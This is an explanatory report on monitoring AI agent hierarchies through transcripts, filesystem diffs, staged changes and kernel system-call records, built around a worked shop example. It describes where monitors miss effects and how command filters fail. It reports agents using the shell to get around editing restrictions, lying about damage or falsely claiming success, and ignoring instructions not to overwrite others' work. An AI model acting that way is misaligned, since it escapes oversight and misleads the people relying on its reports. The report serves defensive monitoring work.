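# Monitoring the state changes and side effects of AI agent hierarchies

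## Agent hierarchies, shared state and what messages leave out

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can edit files, run commands and call outside services. In an agent hierarchy, one agent splits a task and delegates the parts to others. A monitor is a program, model or person that reads records of what the agents do and flags whatever breaks a rule. The agents' messages to each other are the easiest record to read, but they are incomplete, because most of what agents change is in files, running programs and outside services, and nothing requires an agent to mention those changes.

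### The loop that runs an agent

The *harness* is the program that runs the model. A model only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder", which the harness carries out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a message to the user and the turn ends.

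In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness records the request and the returned text under the same call number. The messages, tool calls and results that the model saw form the *transcript* of the run. These two entries record almost everything that a file-printing command does, but they may omit nearly everything that a command running a test suite does. The suite can start other programs, rewrite a dozen files and then print one line, and only that line is added to the transcript.

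This is why, as Bolin puts it, an agent's output "is not limited to the assistant message"; the main product is often the code on the user's disk. For monitoring, a *side effect* is any change or disclosure that an action causes beyond the text it returns, whether or not the user asked for it.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. A monitor that reads the model's input after that sees this list instead of the earlier conversation, and would need a separately stored log to see the original calls.

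### Orchestrators and subagents

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task and delegates the parts to other agents, called *subagents*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a lead agent draws up a plan, starts three to five subagents at once and combines what they find. The benefit is extra capacity, since each subagent has its own conversation and its own allowance of text. The arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

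Delegation also keeps detail away from the orchestrator, which developers count as a benefit. OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends that subagents return summaries instead of raw output, so that test logs and error traces do not bury the requirements in the main conversation. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the parent receives only a subagent's final message, without the tool calls or their results, and may condense that message further when it answers the user. Subagents in this toolkit can start their own subagents, so a fact may be condensed several times before a person reads it.

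### Factored cognition, where messages would be enough

Reading the messages would be enough in factored cognition, a design several years older than these systems and named by the non-profit research organisation Ought. Ought (2018) explained in a talk that the design closely follows Paul Christiano's idea of amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn.

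Each question gets a *workspace*, where a worker can write notes, ask subquestions and send a reply. A different worker answers each subquestion in a new workspace and may split it again, until the pieces are small enough to answer directly. No worker spends more than about 15 minutes. Each workspace is isolated from the others, except that it receives its question and the answers to its subquestions.

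Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The top worker asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. It then asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5019, and replies 1,761,669. If the worker on 50 × 5019 had sent 250,590 instead, the final answer would be wrong, and a reader of the message log could identify the message that introduced the error.

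The general argument is short. Ought treats the worker as a stateless function $H$ from the contents of the workspace to the next action. If node $v$ has received the question $q_v$ and, so far, the replies $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its subquestions, its next action is

$$a_v = H(q_v, r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

The formula omits the worker's notes, which derive from the same inputs. Every argument of $H$ is a message. A node that asks no subquestions depends only on its question, its parent depends on its own question and the replies it receives, and so on up to the root. Nodes therefore influence each other only through messages, and a complete message log contains every such influence. Ought describes this as "no unobserved latent state".

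A log like this is complete but not easy to understand. It shows what passed between workers but not what each worker thought, though the time limit restricts how much thinking goes unrecorded. Ought also worried that the computation as a whole could go wrong even if every worker acted sensibly on what they could see, and proposed a command that would give the entire tree to further workers to inspect.

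The argument also holds for large data, provided that the data cannot change. A worker who has to summarize a book gets a pointer to it and opens it a passage at a time. Ought wanted data structures that nobody can modify in place, because if a change could reach distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent, each worker's task would be less clear. This restriction also protects the log, since a pointer always leads to the same contents, and anyone who has the message and the stored data therefore knows what the recipient could read.

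In the basic scheme, the tree affects the outside world only through its final answer. It is harder to include a user in conversation or a computer that keeps its state, because these change with each interaction and workers with direct access would interfere with each other. One remedy Ought considered was an uncopyable pointer to the outside resource. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the resource's reply includes a new one, so all interactions with the resource form a single chain of messages.

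Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a proposal for a practical system, already departed from the pure scheme. It added workspaces that can be edited after they have answered, because plain recursion puts so much responsibility on each worker. These edits were still meant to be traceable, since a changed answer would mark the workspaces that depended on it as stale.

### Shared state in working systems

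Agents in present systems have separate conversations but share most other things. According to *Multiagent orchestration*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, all agents in a session share one sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), one filesystem and one set of credentials, while each agent has its own conversation history. A developer can give only one predefined agent access to an outside service, but all the agents still share the files. *Shared state* means the files, memory, databases and other resources that more than one agent can read or change.

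In its account of its research system, Anthropic recommends that subagents store their work externally, for instance in files, and pass a lightweight reference back to the coordinator, because long results lose information when agents retell them from one conversation to the next. This looks much like Ought's pointer, except that a file path leads to whatever the file contains when it is read. If another agent or a script rewrites the file before the recipient reads it, the recipient gets different information even though the message hasn't changed.

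Messages don't have to follow the tree either. Anthropic also offers agent teams, whose members share a task list and write to each other directly. Agents can also cooperate without writing to each other. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, for example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put several programming agents in one folder under a manager. The programmers coordinated by reading each other's code and the comments they had left about what a block was for.

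To keep this from going wrong, their system, STORM, gives every file a version number and remembers which version of each file an agent has read. It accepts a write only if, for every file $g$ that the agent has read,

$$v_g^{\text{obs}} = v_g^{\text{cur}},$$

meaning that the version the agent observed is still the current one. Otherwise it rejects the write and returns the updated content. In a comparison run without this check, the researchers merely instructed agents to keep to their own part of the work; the agents frequently broke the rule and silently overwrote each other's changes.

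Giving each agent a private copy of the project and merging the copies at the end would restore some of Ought's isolation. On a set of programming tasks, Liu and colleagues found that this approach did worse than STORM's shared folder with all three models they tried. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average project passed 63.8% of its tests under private copies and 82.5% in the shared folder. These results come from one research group testing its own system, but they give developers a reason to have agents work in the same files, so monitors have reason to expect this arrangement.

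Agents can make heavy use of those files. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a transcript-analysis tool from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The orchestrator launched subagents 79 times, and delegated work accounted for 89% of the 13 million tokens generated. The researchers searched the logs for cases in which one session (a separately logged conversation or task) read a file that another session had written. They found 922 such records across 131 sessions, including 346 between subagents. About two-thirds of the records involved the manuscript folder, which held drafts, reviews and build files.

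The count comes from a single run and is probably low, because the analysis left out some shell commands and direct messages. A recorded read also doesn't show that the reader used what it found. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that harnesses record file versions and the contents each read returned as well, which would make it easier to follow a contribution from one agent to the next.

### What people mean by "the transcript"

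An agent's "transcript" can refer to quite different records. Sometimes it means the *final messages*, the closing reports that subagents send to the orchestrator and the orchestrator sends to the user. These are short, and the agents decide what goes into them.

The *tool-call log* is much fuller. It contains each request that a model made and each result that the harness returned, and is the transcript in the strict sense. A hierarchy usually has several of these logs. Anthropic's toolkit stores subagent transcripts in separate files, so a monitor that has only the orchestrator's file has the subagents' final messages and little else about their work. Even the full collection is a list of requests and replies. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agent runs, distinguishes what happened in a run from what influenced an outcome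 and from what evidence supports that outcome. For example, a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. A log can also contain a wrong number in one agent's command and a wrong payment in another agent's call, with nothing to connect the two.

A *record of effects* lists what changed and what leaked, such as files, processes, payments and secrets. Logging tool calls does not produce this record, because a call is a request and its effects depend on the programs and services that receive it. Someone has to observe the filesystem, the operating system or the outside service. Developers can also use the record to evaluate agents. Anthropic advises judging agents that modify lasting state by the final state they reach, since agents take many valid routes to the same goal. That requires inspecting the state itself rather than relying on the agent's final message.

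### A run with six effects

Suppose a small online shop uses an orchestrator with two subagents in one filesystem. Subagent A is to update a dependency (a software library that the shop's code relies on), run the tests and prepare a list of refunds. Subagent B is to pay the refunds on the list. Three customers are due 20, 35 and 50 euros. The run has six effects:

1. A changes a version number in a dependency file with the harness's edit tool.
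2. A runs the tests. The test command starts a script, and the script rewrites a settings file outside the project.
3. The same script reads a private key file.
4. A runs a shell command that starts another script, which creates a temporary file and then deletes it. The log contains the command and not the script's text.
5. A writes `refunds.csv` by a shell command and enters 350 euros where 35 belongs. B reads the file.
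6. B's payment call for the 50-euro refund times out. B repeats the call, and the payment service, which had in fact carried out the original request, pays again.

A's final message is "tests pass, list ready", and B's is "three refunds issued". The shop has paid out 470 euros when it owed 105, a script has read one of the shop's keys, and a settings file that may affect other projects has changed since that morning.

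Neither message is false on a natural reading, since the tests did pass, the list exists, and three customers have received money. The orchestrator ends up with the wrong picture without any misreporting, though agents do sometimes misreport their work. A may not know about the settings file or the key, because the test script was responsible for both and printed nothing about them. Asking A for a longer and more candid report would not reveal them.

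Under Ought's rules, much of this could not have happened out of sight. A would have had to reply with the amounts, or with a pointer to a list that nobody could alter, and the orchestrator would have passed that on to B. The 350 would then be in the messages or in the stored data behind them. The settings file, the key and the temporary file would not have been involved, since a workspace has no machine to act on. If B had reached the payment service through a pointer that nobody can copy, the call that timed out would have used up the pointer, and without a reply B would not have received a new one for a second attempt. The customer would have got 50 euros only once, but B would have had no way to find out whether the money had been sent.

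## Filesystem snapshots, diffs and staged changes

Three of the six effects in the shop's run are still on the disk when the agents finish: the edited dependency file, the rewritten settings file and the refund list. A monitor can find them without reading any messages by comparing the disk before and after the run. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system's state, and a *state diff* is the list of differences between two snapshots.

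### A diff, step by step

System administrators compared snapshots to detect intruders long before anyone ran AI agents. *The AIDE manual* (Lehti, Haber and colleagues) describes a program that builds a database of a machine's files while the machine is new and later checks the disk against it. The same steps work for detecting an agent's changes to files.

Someone first chooses the scope, meaning the folders to record. The project folder is small, which makes it the obvious choice, but recording only that folder would miss the shop's settings file.

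For each file in scope, the program records the path, type, size, owner, permissions (who may read, change or run the file) and a hash. A *hash* is a short string that a fixed calculation produces from a file's contents, however long the file is. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards agency NIST, defines several such calculations. According to NIST, any change to the input will very probably give a different hash, and finding two inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible. The program can therefore check whether a file has changed without keeping the old contents.

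Comparing file sizes and modification dates would not be enough to detect every change. Changing a version number from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 doesn't change the dependency file's size, and programs can reset a file's modification date. Lehti and colleagues note that some intruders' toolkits make this trivial.

After the agent has run, the program records everything again and classifies each path:

```
function SNAPSHOT(scope, exclusions):
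    record = empty table
    for each file in scope that no exclusion matches:
        record[path] = (type, size, owner, permissions, HASH(contents))
    return record

before = SNAPSHOT(scope, exclusions)
run the agent
after  = SNAPSHOT(scope, exclusions)

for each path in before or after:
    if path is missing from before:   report "created"
    else if path is missing from after:   report "deleted"
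    else:
        if type or hash differs:            report "changed"
        if owner or permissions differ:     report "re-permissioned"
```

A renamed file comes out as one deletion and one creation, unless the program also looks for matching hashes. Suppose the scope is the home folder of the account that the shop's agents run under, with the project inside it. The diff is then:

```
changed    shop/requirements.txt
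created    shop/refunds.csv
changed    .config/testtool/settings.toml
```

A hash shows that a file changed but not how. The monitor needs the file's contents to see the new version number or the figure of 350, so tools that display line-by-line differences keep copies of the files. Recognizing that 350 is wrong also takes a rule or some other knowledge of what the customer was owed, which the diff doesn't provide.

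### Ways to obtain the second snapshot

Rescanning the whole filesystem is the simplest way to find changes, but it wastes the most work. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that search for a fix by trying a step and undoing it if it fails. On average, one step changed about 0.005% of the filesystem's state, so a scan that hashes every file would read roughly 20,000 times as much data as the agent had changed.

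Programs usually avoid reading every file in full to find changes. Git, the version control system, compares each file's size, timestamps and a few other fields with values it saved earlier, and generally skips reading the contents if they match. If a program edits a file immediately after Git has recorded it, without changing its size, the timestamp can stay the same and the file looks unmodified. To catch such edits, Git rereads any file whose timestamp is the same as or later than that of its index, the file that holds the saved values.

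**Version control** gives a monitor readable diffs with almost no extra effort, since most software projects already use it, but it has large gaps. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that Git misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or large. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. The only permission it compares is whether a file is executable, so its diff would not show that a key file had become readable by everyone.

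Several coding agents keep a separate "shadow" repository so that users can undo changes. Cline saves a new version of the project files to one after every tool use, including shell commands, though its *Checkpoints* page warns that this can be slow and use a lot of storage on very large projects. According to *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI saves a version before it runs an approved file-modifying tool, but only if the user has turned the feature on. Kiro, another coding agent, does not track files outside the working directory. OpenDev, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs only the file operations made through its own tools, along with each file's previous contents. It also takes a shadow snapshot at every step that modifies files.

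Claude Code's checkpoints are narrower still. The harness creates one for each user prompt and, according to Anthropic, tracks only edits made with its own editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. It usually does not capture subagents' edits either. In the shop's run, these checkpoints would probably contain none of the six effects. A subagent edited the dependency file, a script rewrote the settings, and a shell command produced the refund list. The checkpoints are designed for quick undo, and a monitor shouldn't treat them as an audit log.

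**Copy-on-write layers** produce the diff as a by-product. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes the version built into Linux, which presents a read-only lower folder and a writable upper folder as if they were one. When a program opens a lower file for writing, the system first copies it to the upper folder, and all changes go to the copy. A deletion leaves a marker, called a whiteout, that hides the original. The upper folder therefore holds every change, so no scan is needed to find them. It can also hold unchanged files, because the system copies a file as soon as a program opens it for writing, even if the program then writes nothing. A single layer keeps no history, only the latest version of each file.

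DeltaBox restores the history by freezing the current layer at each checkpoint and adding a new one on top. Checkpointing files and running programs together takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the model generates its next step. Dong and colleagues report that the usual alternatives take 100 milliseconds to 1 second for creating a second Git working folder, up to 10 seconds for copying a directory, and 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds for saving a whole virtual machine.

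**A filesystem that records each change** removes the need to compare snapshots. Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes* describes AgentFS, which keeps an agent's files in a database, records every file operation and tool call, and can list the files that the agent created, modified or deleted. Of the four methods, only this one can detect a file that exists for half a second. It doesn't record anything that happens outside the folders it manages.

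### How often to take a snapshot

A diff for a whole session shows only the net result. If A had first written the correct 35 euros and replaced it with 350 an hour later, the session diff would show only a new file containing 350. It also wouldn't show which command, from which agent, changed the settings. With a snapshot after every command, the monitor can see that the settings changed while A ran the tests, and can go directly to the test script.

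In *Before the First Edit?*, Varun (2026) tested whether a harness's planning advice reaches a coding agent before its first change to the source code. The final patch usually doesn't show whether the first change came before or after a particular tool call, so Varun hashed all Python files before and after every action. In one set of 76 runs, 15 changed Python source, and the advice came before the first observed change in all 15. The result applies only to Python files, so an earlier edit to a configuration file would not have counted as the first change.

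Recovery and monitoring call for different snapshot intervals. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for undoing agents' actions that takes snapshots between tool calls, but not necessarily after each one. This is fine for recovery, because a user needs only one good state to return to. To identify which command did the damage, however, a monitor has to go through every call between two snapshots.

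Even snapshots taken before and after every command can tie a change to the command that caused it only if nothing else is writing at the time. If B works in the same folder while A's tests run, both agents' changes end up in the same diff. A background program that A started earlier may also write during a later, harmless command. Snapshots also miss the intermediate states of a long command, such as a test suite that runs for twenty minutes.

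### Noise, and the risk of leaving it out

A single test run can rewrite hundreds of caches, logs and compiled files, and these real changes can make it hard to find the one line about the settings file. If the diff includes modification dates, it also lists files that a program rewrote with identical contents and folders that had a file added to them.

Lehti and colleagues recommend ignoring folders that change constantly, such as those for logs and temporary files, because few people will read long reports every day. They also warn that an intruder can hide files in whatever the administrator has excluded. A carelessly written exclusion rule makes this easier. For example, a rule meant only for the file `/var/adm/utmp` also matches a new folder called `/var/adm/utmp_root_kit` if its pattern lacks an end marker.

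An agent can unintentionally do damage in an excluded location. Developers often reuse the project's `.gitignore` as the exclusion list, which typically includes the `.env` file, where programs keep passwords. Narrowing the checks on a file is safer than skipping it entirely. AIDE, for example, has a rule for files that should only grow, such as logs, and a program that compares hashes can ignore modification dates. Another option is to record the full diff and filter only the view that the monitor reads first, so that a bad exclusion may delay the monitor but the evidence is still available.

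Small legitimate changes also accumulate after the baseline is taken. The manual recommends updating the baseline occasionally, always by hand, and keeping it on read-only media. An automatic update would add any unwanted changes made since the last update to the baseline.

### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues' paper at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference, includes the first systematic study of how coding agents misuse files. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them GitHub issues, covering 13 harnesses. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They developed their labels by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

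The impact figures come from the 207 incidents and attacks, and each percentage leaves out reports in which the answer was unknown:

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or corrupted files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project in 42%: system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on unaware 68%, recognized the harm and apologized 21%, lied about it 11% |
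| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully or not at all 40% |

For monitoring, the 68% matters most. In most of these cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so neither its final message nor a follow-up question would have revealed the problem. The 42% is a strong reason not to limit the scope to the project folder. The 40% of cases without full recovery consist of total losses (23% of all cases) and partial losses (17%), such as work that the user had not yet committed to Git.

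These are shares of public reports, not of agent runs, so they don't show how often agents do harm. The 8% of cases that the affected user never discovered come from security researchers. The true share is probably higher, because cases that nobody noticed could not be reported.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes across all 290 reports, many of which had more than one. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. Many harness failures came from checking commands instead of their effects. In 77 reports the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on the harness's editing tools. In 52 a filter on the text of commands failed. For example, a filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` doesn't stop a Python script that calls `os.remove`. Users who approve commands one by one can't do much better, because a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't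 show them what the script will do. In 80 reports the user had stopped reviewing commands and approved everything automatically, known as "YOLO mode".

### Staging, snapshots and permissions in YoloFS

YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real disk. Add-ons for Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI run each agent command inside it, so every file access by the command or any program it starts goes through YoloFS.

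*Staging* means keeping an agent's changes separate from the real system until someone accepts or discards them. When a program opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, and the program changes the copy. A table in memory maps each path to a stored copy, to a file on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. The agent sees the disk as if its changes had taken effect, but it can't commit them to the real disk or abort them. The user does that at the end, after reviewing the net changes. Aborting leaves the real disk untouched.

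YoloFS also appends each change in the table to a *journal*. By default it adds a marker after every command, so the entries between two markers belong to one command. Each entry includes what the path pointed to before, so YoloFS can work out the command's diff from those entries alone. After a marker, the next write to an already staged file goes to a new copy, and YoloFS keeps the old version. But within one command, repeated writes to the same copy leave no entries, and only the last contents remain.

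YoloFS shows the agent the diff after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. After a rollback, YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in the journal, whereas some older filesystems discard them. Keeping them is useful to a monitor because a failed attempt may be the most interesting part of a run.

Staging doesn't stop an agent from reading a secret, so YoloFS also has permissions that apply before an access. A path can have one of five settings: allow everything, allow reading only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. A rule on a folder covers everything in it unless a more specific rule exists. When a program tries to open a file under an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, operation and process name. If no answer arrives in time, it denies the access. By default, it asks before an agent accesses the user's home folder.

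In the shop's run, a person would therefore be asked about the private key while the tests were running, and could refuse access. The journal records every access that led to a question or a denial, but not reads that a rule already permits. If the owner had earlier allowed the folder containing the key, the script would read the key without leaving an entry.

Staging is also harder to apply to a hierarchy than to one agent. YoloFS gives concurrent sessions isolated views, so with separate sessions B could not read `refunds.csv` until someone committed A's changes. A and B could share one session, but then their changes would be mixed in one journal. Private copies did worse than a shared folder in Liu and colleagues' programming tests, which suggests that isolation can hurt collaborative work. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

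### The trials of YoloFS

To test whether agents would use the diffs, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys something. For example, a code formatter deletes documentation, and a packaging command deletes the source code. The harmful step was in a readable script in three tasks, and behind one or more further scripts or inside a compiled program in the others.

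Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Copilot did equally badly. Codex asked in all 11 whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but gave no hint of the hidden effects. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for destructive changes. When a code checker deleted two files, Claude Code remarked that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the previous snapshot.

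In one of the three misses, a script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original. Claude mentioned the deletion but took it for normal. In the other two, a command reset configuration files, and Claude judged the new contents to be what the task called for. The diff was correct and complete each time, but Claude misjudged it. The changes were still in staging, so a user could have rejected them, but the trial did not test whether a user would have.

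These projects were 10 to 41 lines long, so two missing files are easy to notice. A real build produces far longer diffs, in which an agent may well overlook such a deletion. Models more capable than Sonnet 4.6 are now available and might catch more.

A further 112 tasks tested routine work, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project:

| Set-up | Tasks passed | User interactions per task |
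|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without making it less successful. Codex matched it on both measures, because it lets commands write freely within the project and asks only when a command has to leave the sandbox. A program answered every prompt with "allow", so the figures measure how often a user would have to respond, not whether the responses would be wise.

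YoloFS adds little overhead. It read and wrote a large staged file at within 2% of the speed of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a workload based on real changes to the Linux kernel, the only notable added time was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. The overlay filesystem took 18% longer than YoloFS on the same work, and in a separate test it could not create more than about 50 snapshots. BranchFS, a system from *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) that gives each of an agent's attempts its own copy-on-write branch, added more than two minutes to a 20-second build. On this evidence, speed is no longer a good reason to skip a diff after every command.

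### Effects that leave no difference in the files

The table applies these methods to the shop's run. The last column assumes that both the harness's edit tool and its shell commands write through YoloFS.

| Effect | Session diff, project folder | Session diff, whole disk | Diff per command, whole disk | YoloFS journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependency file edited | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the edit | Yes |
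| 2. Settings file rewritten | No | Yes | Yes, with the test command | Yes |
| 3. Private key read | No | No | No | Only if the user was asked or a rule denied it |
| 4. Temporary file created and deleted | No | No | No | Yes, as two entries |
| 5. Refund list written, then read by B | Writing only | Writing only | Writing only | Writing, and reading only as for the key |
| 6. Customer paid twice | No | No | No | No |

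Reading a file doesn't change its contents or hash. AIDE can record the time of last access, but a scan that hashes the file also reads it and can overwrite that time. The temporary file is absent from both snapshots, even with one diff per command, because a single command created and removed it. A monitor can show what the script did with the file only if it traces the processes that the command started.

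None of the columns identifies the agent. A file's owner is a user account, and A and B share one.

Filesystem snapshots also omit memory. Dong and colleagues found that a step altered an average of 12.2% of the memory of running programs, compared with 0.005% for files. If a user restores only the files, a running program may keep using contents that are no longer on disk. Restoring files also leaves an agent's conversation unchanged. If B has already read the figure of 350, it stays in B's conversation after the refund list is restored, and B may still pay that amount.

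Discarding staged files also doesn't get the money back. Guo and colleagues note that staging can cancel an effect only before its release. A system that restores only local files can also leave a report that contradicts a remote database. Their system therefore records a *compensating action* for each supported remote change. For instance, it saves the old values of a database row so that it can write them back. Compensating for the duplicate payment would require a payment service that can reverse a transfer. No such action exists for a disclosure. If the test script sent the private key to someone, the shop will have to replace the key even if it discards every file the script touched.

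## Recording executed commands and the processes they start

Even a diff after each command doesn't show which program changed the shop's settings or that the private key was read. To learn these things, a monitor needs a record of what the command did while it was running.

### Four levels of record

Suppose A's test command is `make test`. Make is a tool that looks up the steps of a task in a file in the project, and in the shop's project the first step runs a script, `prepare.py`. A monitor could record this command at four levels:

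```
tool call         agent A, shell tool, {"command": "make test"}

command string    make test

process tree      bash
                    make test
                      python prepare.py
                      pytest

system calls      prepare.py   open for writing   .config/testtool/settings.toml
                  prepare.py   write              212 bytes
                  prepare.py   open for reading   .ssh/id_rsa
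                  prepare.py   read               2,602 bytes
```

Below the tool call is the command string, the text that reaches the shell, which is the program that interprets commands. Next is the process tree, which lists each program that started, its arguments and the program that started it. `prepare.py` first appears at this level. Below that are *system calls*, a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start a process or connect to another machine. Only the system calls show that the script rewrote the settings and read the key. They would also show A's other script creating and deleting the temporary file.

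A record of the command string can't replace records of the lower levels, because the string mostly refers to instructions stored elsewhere. If someone edits `prepare.py`, the same command will do something different the next time it runs.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran agents in small virtual machines and recorded the system calls beneath each logged action. One agent, asked to find invented references in a bibliography, wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles. The transcript records this as one action, but the system calls include 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. In another example, closer to the shop's run, the transcript has a single tool call that ended successfully, while the system calls show a program opening the user's private key and then connecting to an unknown server.

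*AgentTracer* (2026) presents a method for tracing injected instructions through logs of tool calls. It excludes attacks by malicious code because such code can act without producing another tool call.

### Commands that change on the way to the program

The program that runs may not receive the command that the model wrote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, divide the route between them into five hops:

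1. The harness converts the call's arguments into text.
2. A wrapper in the harness passes the text to a shell.
3. The shell parses it.
4. The operating system hands the resulting arguments to the program.
5. The program parses them again.

Any hop can alter the text. For example, `console.log("test")` may lose its quotation marks and arrive as `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test` instead of the string "test".

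A call has *intent-execution correspondence* if every hop receives the action that the call denotes. "Intent" here means the call as the model wrote it, which may or may not be what the user wanted. If $a$ is that action and $r_i$ is the action that the receiver at hop $i$ reads, the hop to blame is the first divergence,

$$\mathrm{FD} = \min\{\, i : r_i \neq a \,\}.$$

Rerunning old commands to find this hop would be unsafe, so Yang and colleagues launch each command as the harness does but replace the program that would execute it with a *witness*, which reports the text it received and executes nothing. The receiver's own parser then determines whether the sent and received texts mean the same thing. Comparing the texts character by character would be less accurate, since different texts can denote the same action. In a human-labelled sample, this comparison flagged 15 of 35 unchanged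 calls as changed.

The main data are 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions of six developers on Windows. The researchers replayed the 11,982 calls that contained the kinds of text a hop might alter, such as code, escape sequences or very long commands. Of these, 1,199 changed, which is 10.0% of the replayed calls and about 2.5% of all calls. For Claude Code's Bash tool, the rate among replayed calls was 12.0%. One fault merged pairs of backslashes. In 80.7% of the calls that had run with this fault, the wrong action ran without a reported error.

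These rates shouldn't be applied to Linux. When a harness on Linux passed the command to its shell as an argument, every measured call arrived as written, including 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers. Commands changed only when the harness processed them first, for instance by typing them into an interactive terminal.

When a changed call fails, the error message refers to the agent's text, so a monitor that reads the transcript will probably attribute the failure to the agent. Of 426 syntax errors in the Windows sessions, Yang and colleagues traced 306 to the route, 84 to the model and 36 to another interpreter that the command had called. They also tested the method on 102 human-labelled failures. It identified 54 of the 56 that the route had caused and wrongly attributed one other failure to the route. A language model that read the whole transcripts attributed 97 of the 102 to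 the agent's model.

A command altered before it runs can make an agent look dishonest. In one test, 13 models wrote a correct command to save work in Git with a given message, but the harness ran it through a PowerShell launch that mishandles quotation marks. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 of the failed runs the agent falsely reported success.

Yang and colleagues also built a repair that either delivers a call in a form the faulty hop can't alter or refuses to run it. With the agents' recorded actions held fixed, it rescued 137 of 173 benchmark tasks that had failed with a changed call. A monitor that can't repair the harness can at least record the arguments each program received when it started and compare them with the tool call. The shop's wrong refund would pass this comparison because the error was already in A's own command, which contains 350.

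### Recording from inside the kernel

A program normally has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A recorder in the kernel can therefore log these actions without relying on the agent, the harness or the scripts to report them.

*eBPF* is a mechanism for running small programs inside the Linux kernel when chosen events occur. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will access only valid memory, and rejects it if it can't verify both. An administrator attaches the program to a hook, such as the point at which a process starts. Each time the event occurs, the program writes a record to a buffer, with details such as the process number and the file path. An ordinary program outside the kernel moves the records from the buffer to storage.

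*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares the available hooks. Tracepoints are predefined places in the kernel that stay fairly stable between versions. Kprobes can attach to almost any kernel function, and uprobes to functions in ordinary programs, but both are more likely to break when the software changes. For the shop's test command, a hook on process starts would record the process tree, a hook on file opening would record access to the settings file and the key, and a hook on connections would show whether the script contacted anyone afterwards.

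An older method, ptrace, attaches a tracing program to the process it watches. It is less efficient because control switches between the kernel and the tracer. eBPF avoids most of this switching, but its overhead depends on the workload. When Houssel and colleagues recorded system calls with three types of eBPF program, CPU time rose by 0.8% to 1.7% for a stream of web connections, by 1.2% to 1.3% for starting processes, and by 8.1% to 9.1% for writing files. Each workload repeated one operation 50,000 times, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model should slow down less.

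By default, only privileged users can load eBPF programs, so the recorder is outside the agent's control only if the agent lacks administrator rights. Houssel and colleagues examined 13 recording tools and concluded that most can't guarantee that their events are unaltered and complete.

### The semantic gap

A kernel record of the test run would show that `prepare.py` read the private key. It wouldn't show what A had been asked to do, or whether the tests need a key, for example to check that the shop can sign its orders. The transcript contains the request to run the tests but nothing about the key. This split between records of intent and records of actions is called the *semantic gap*.

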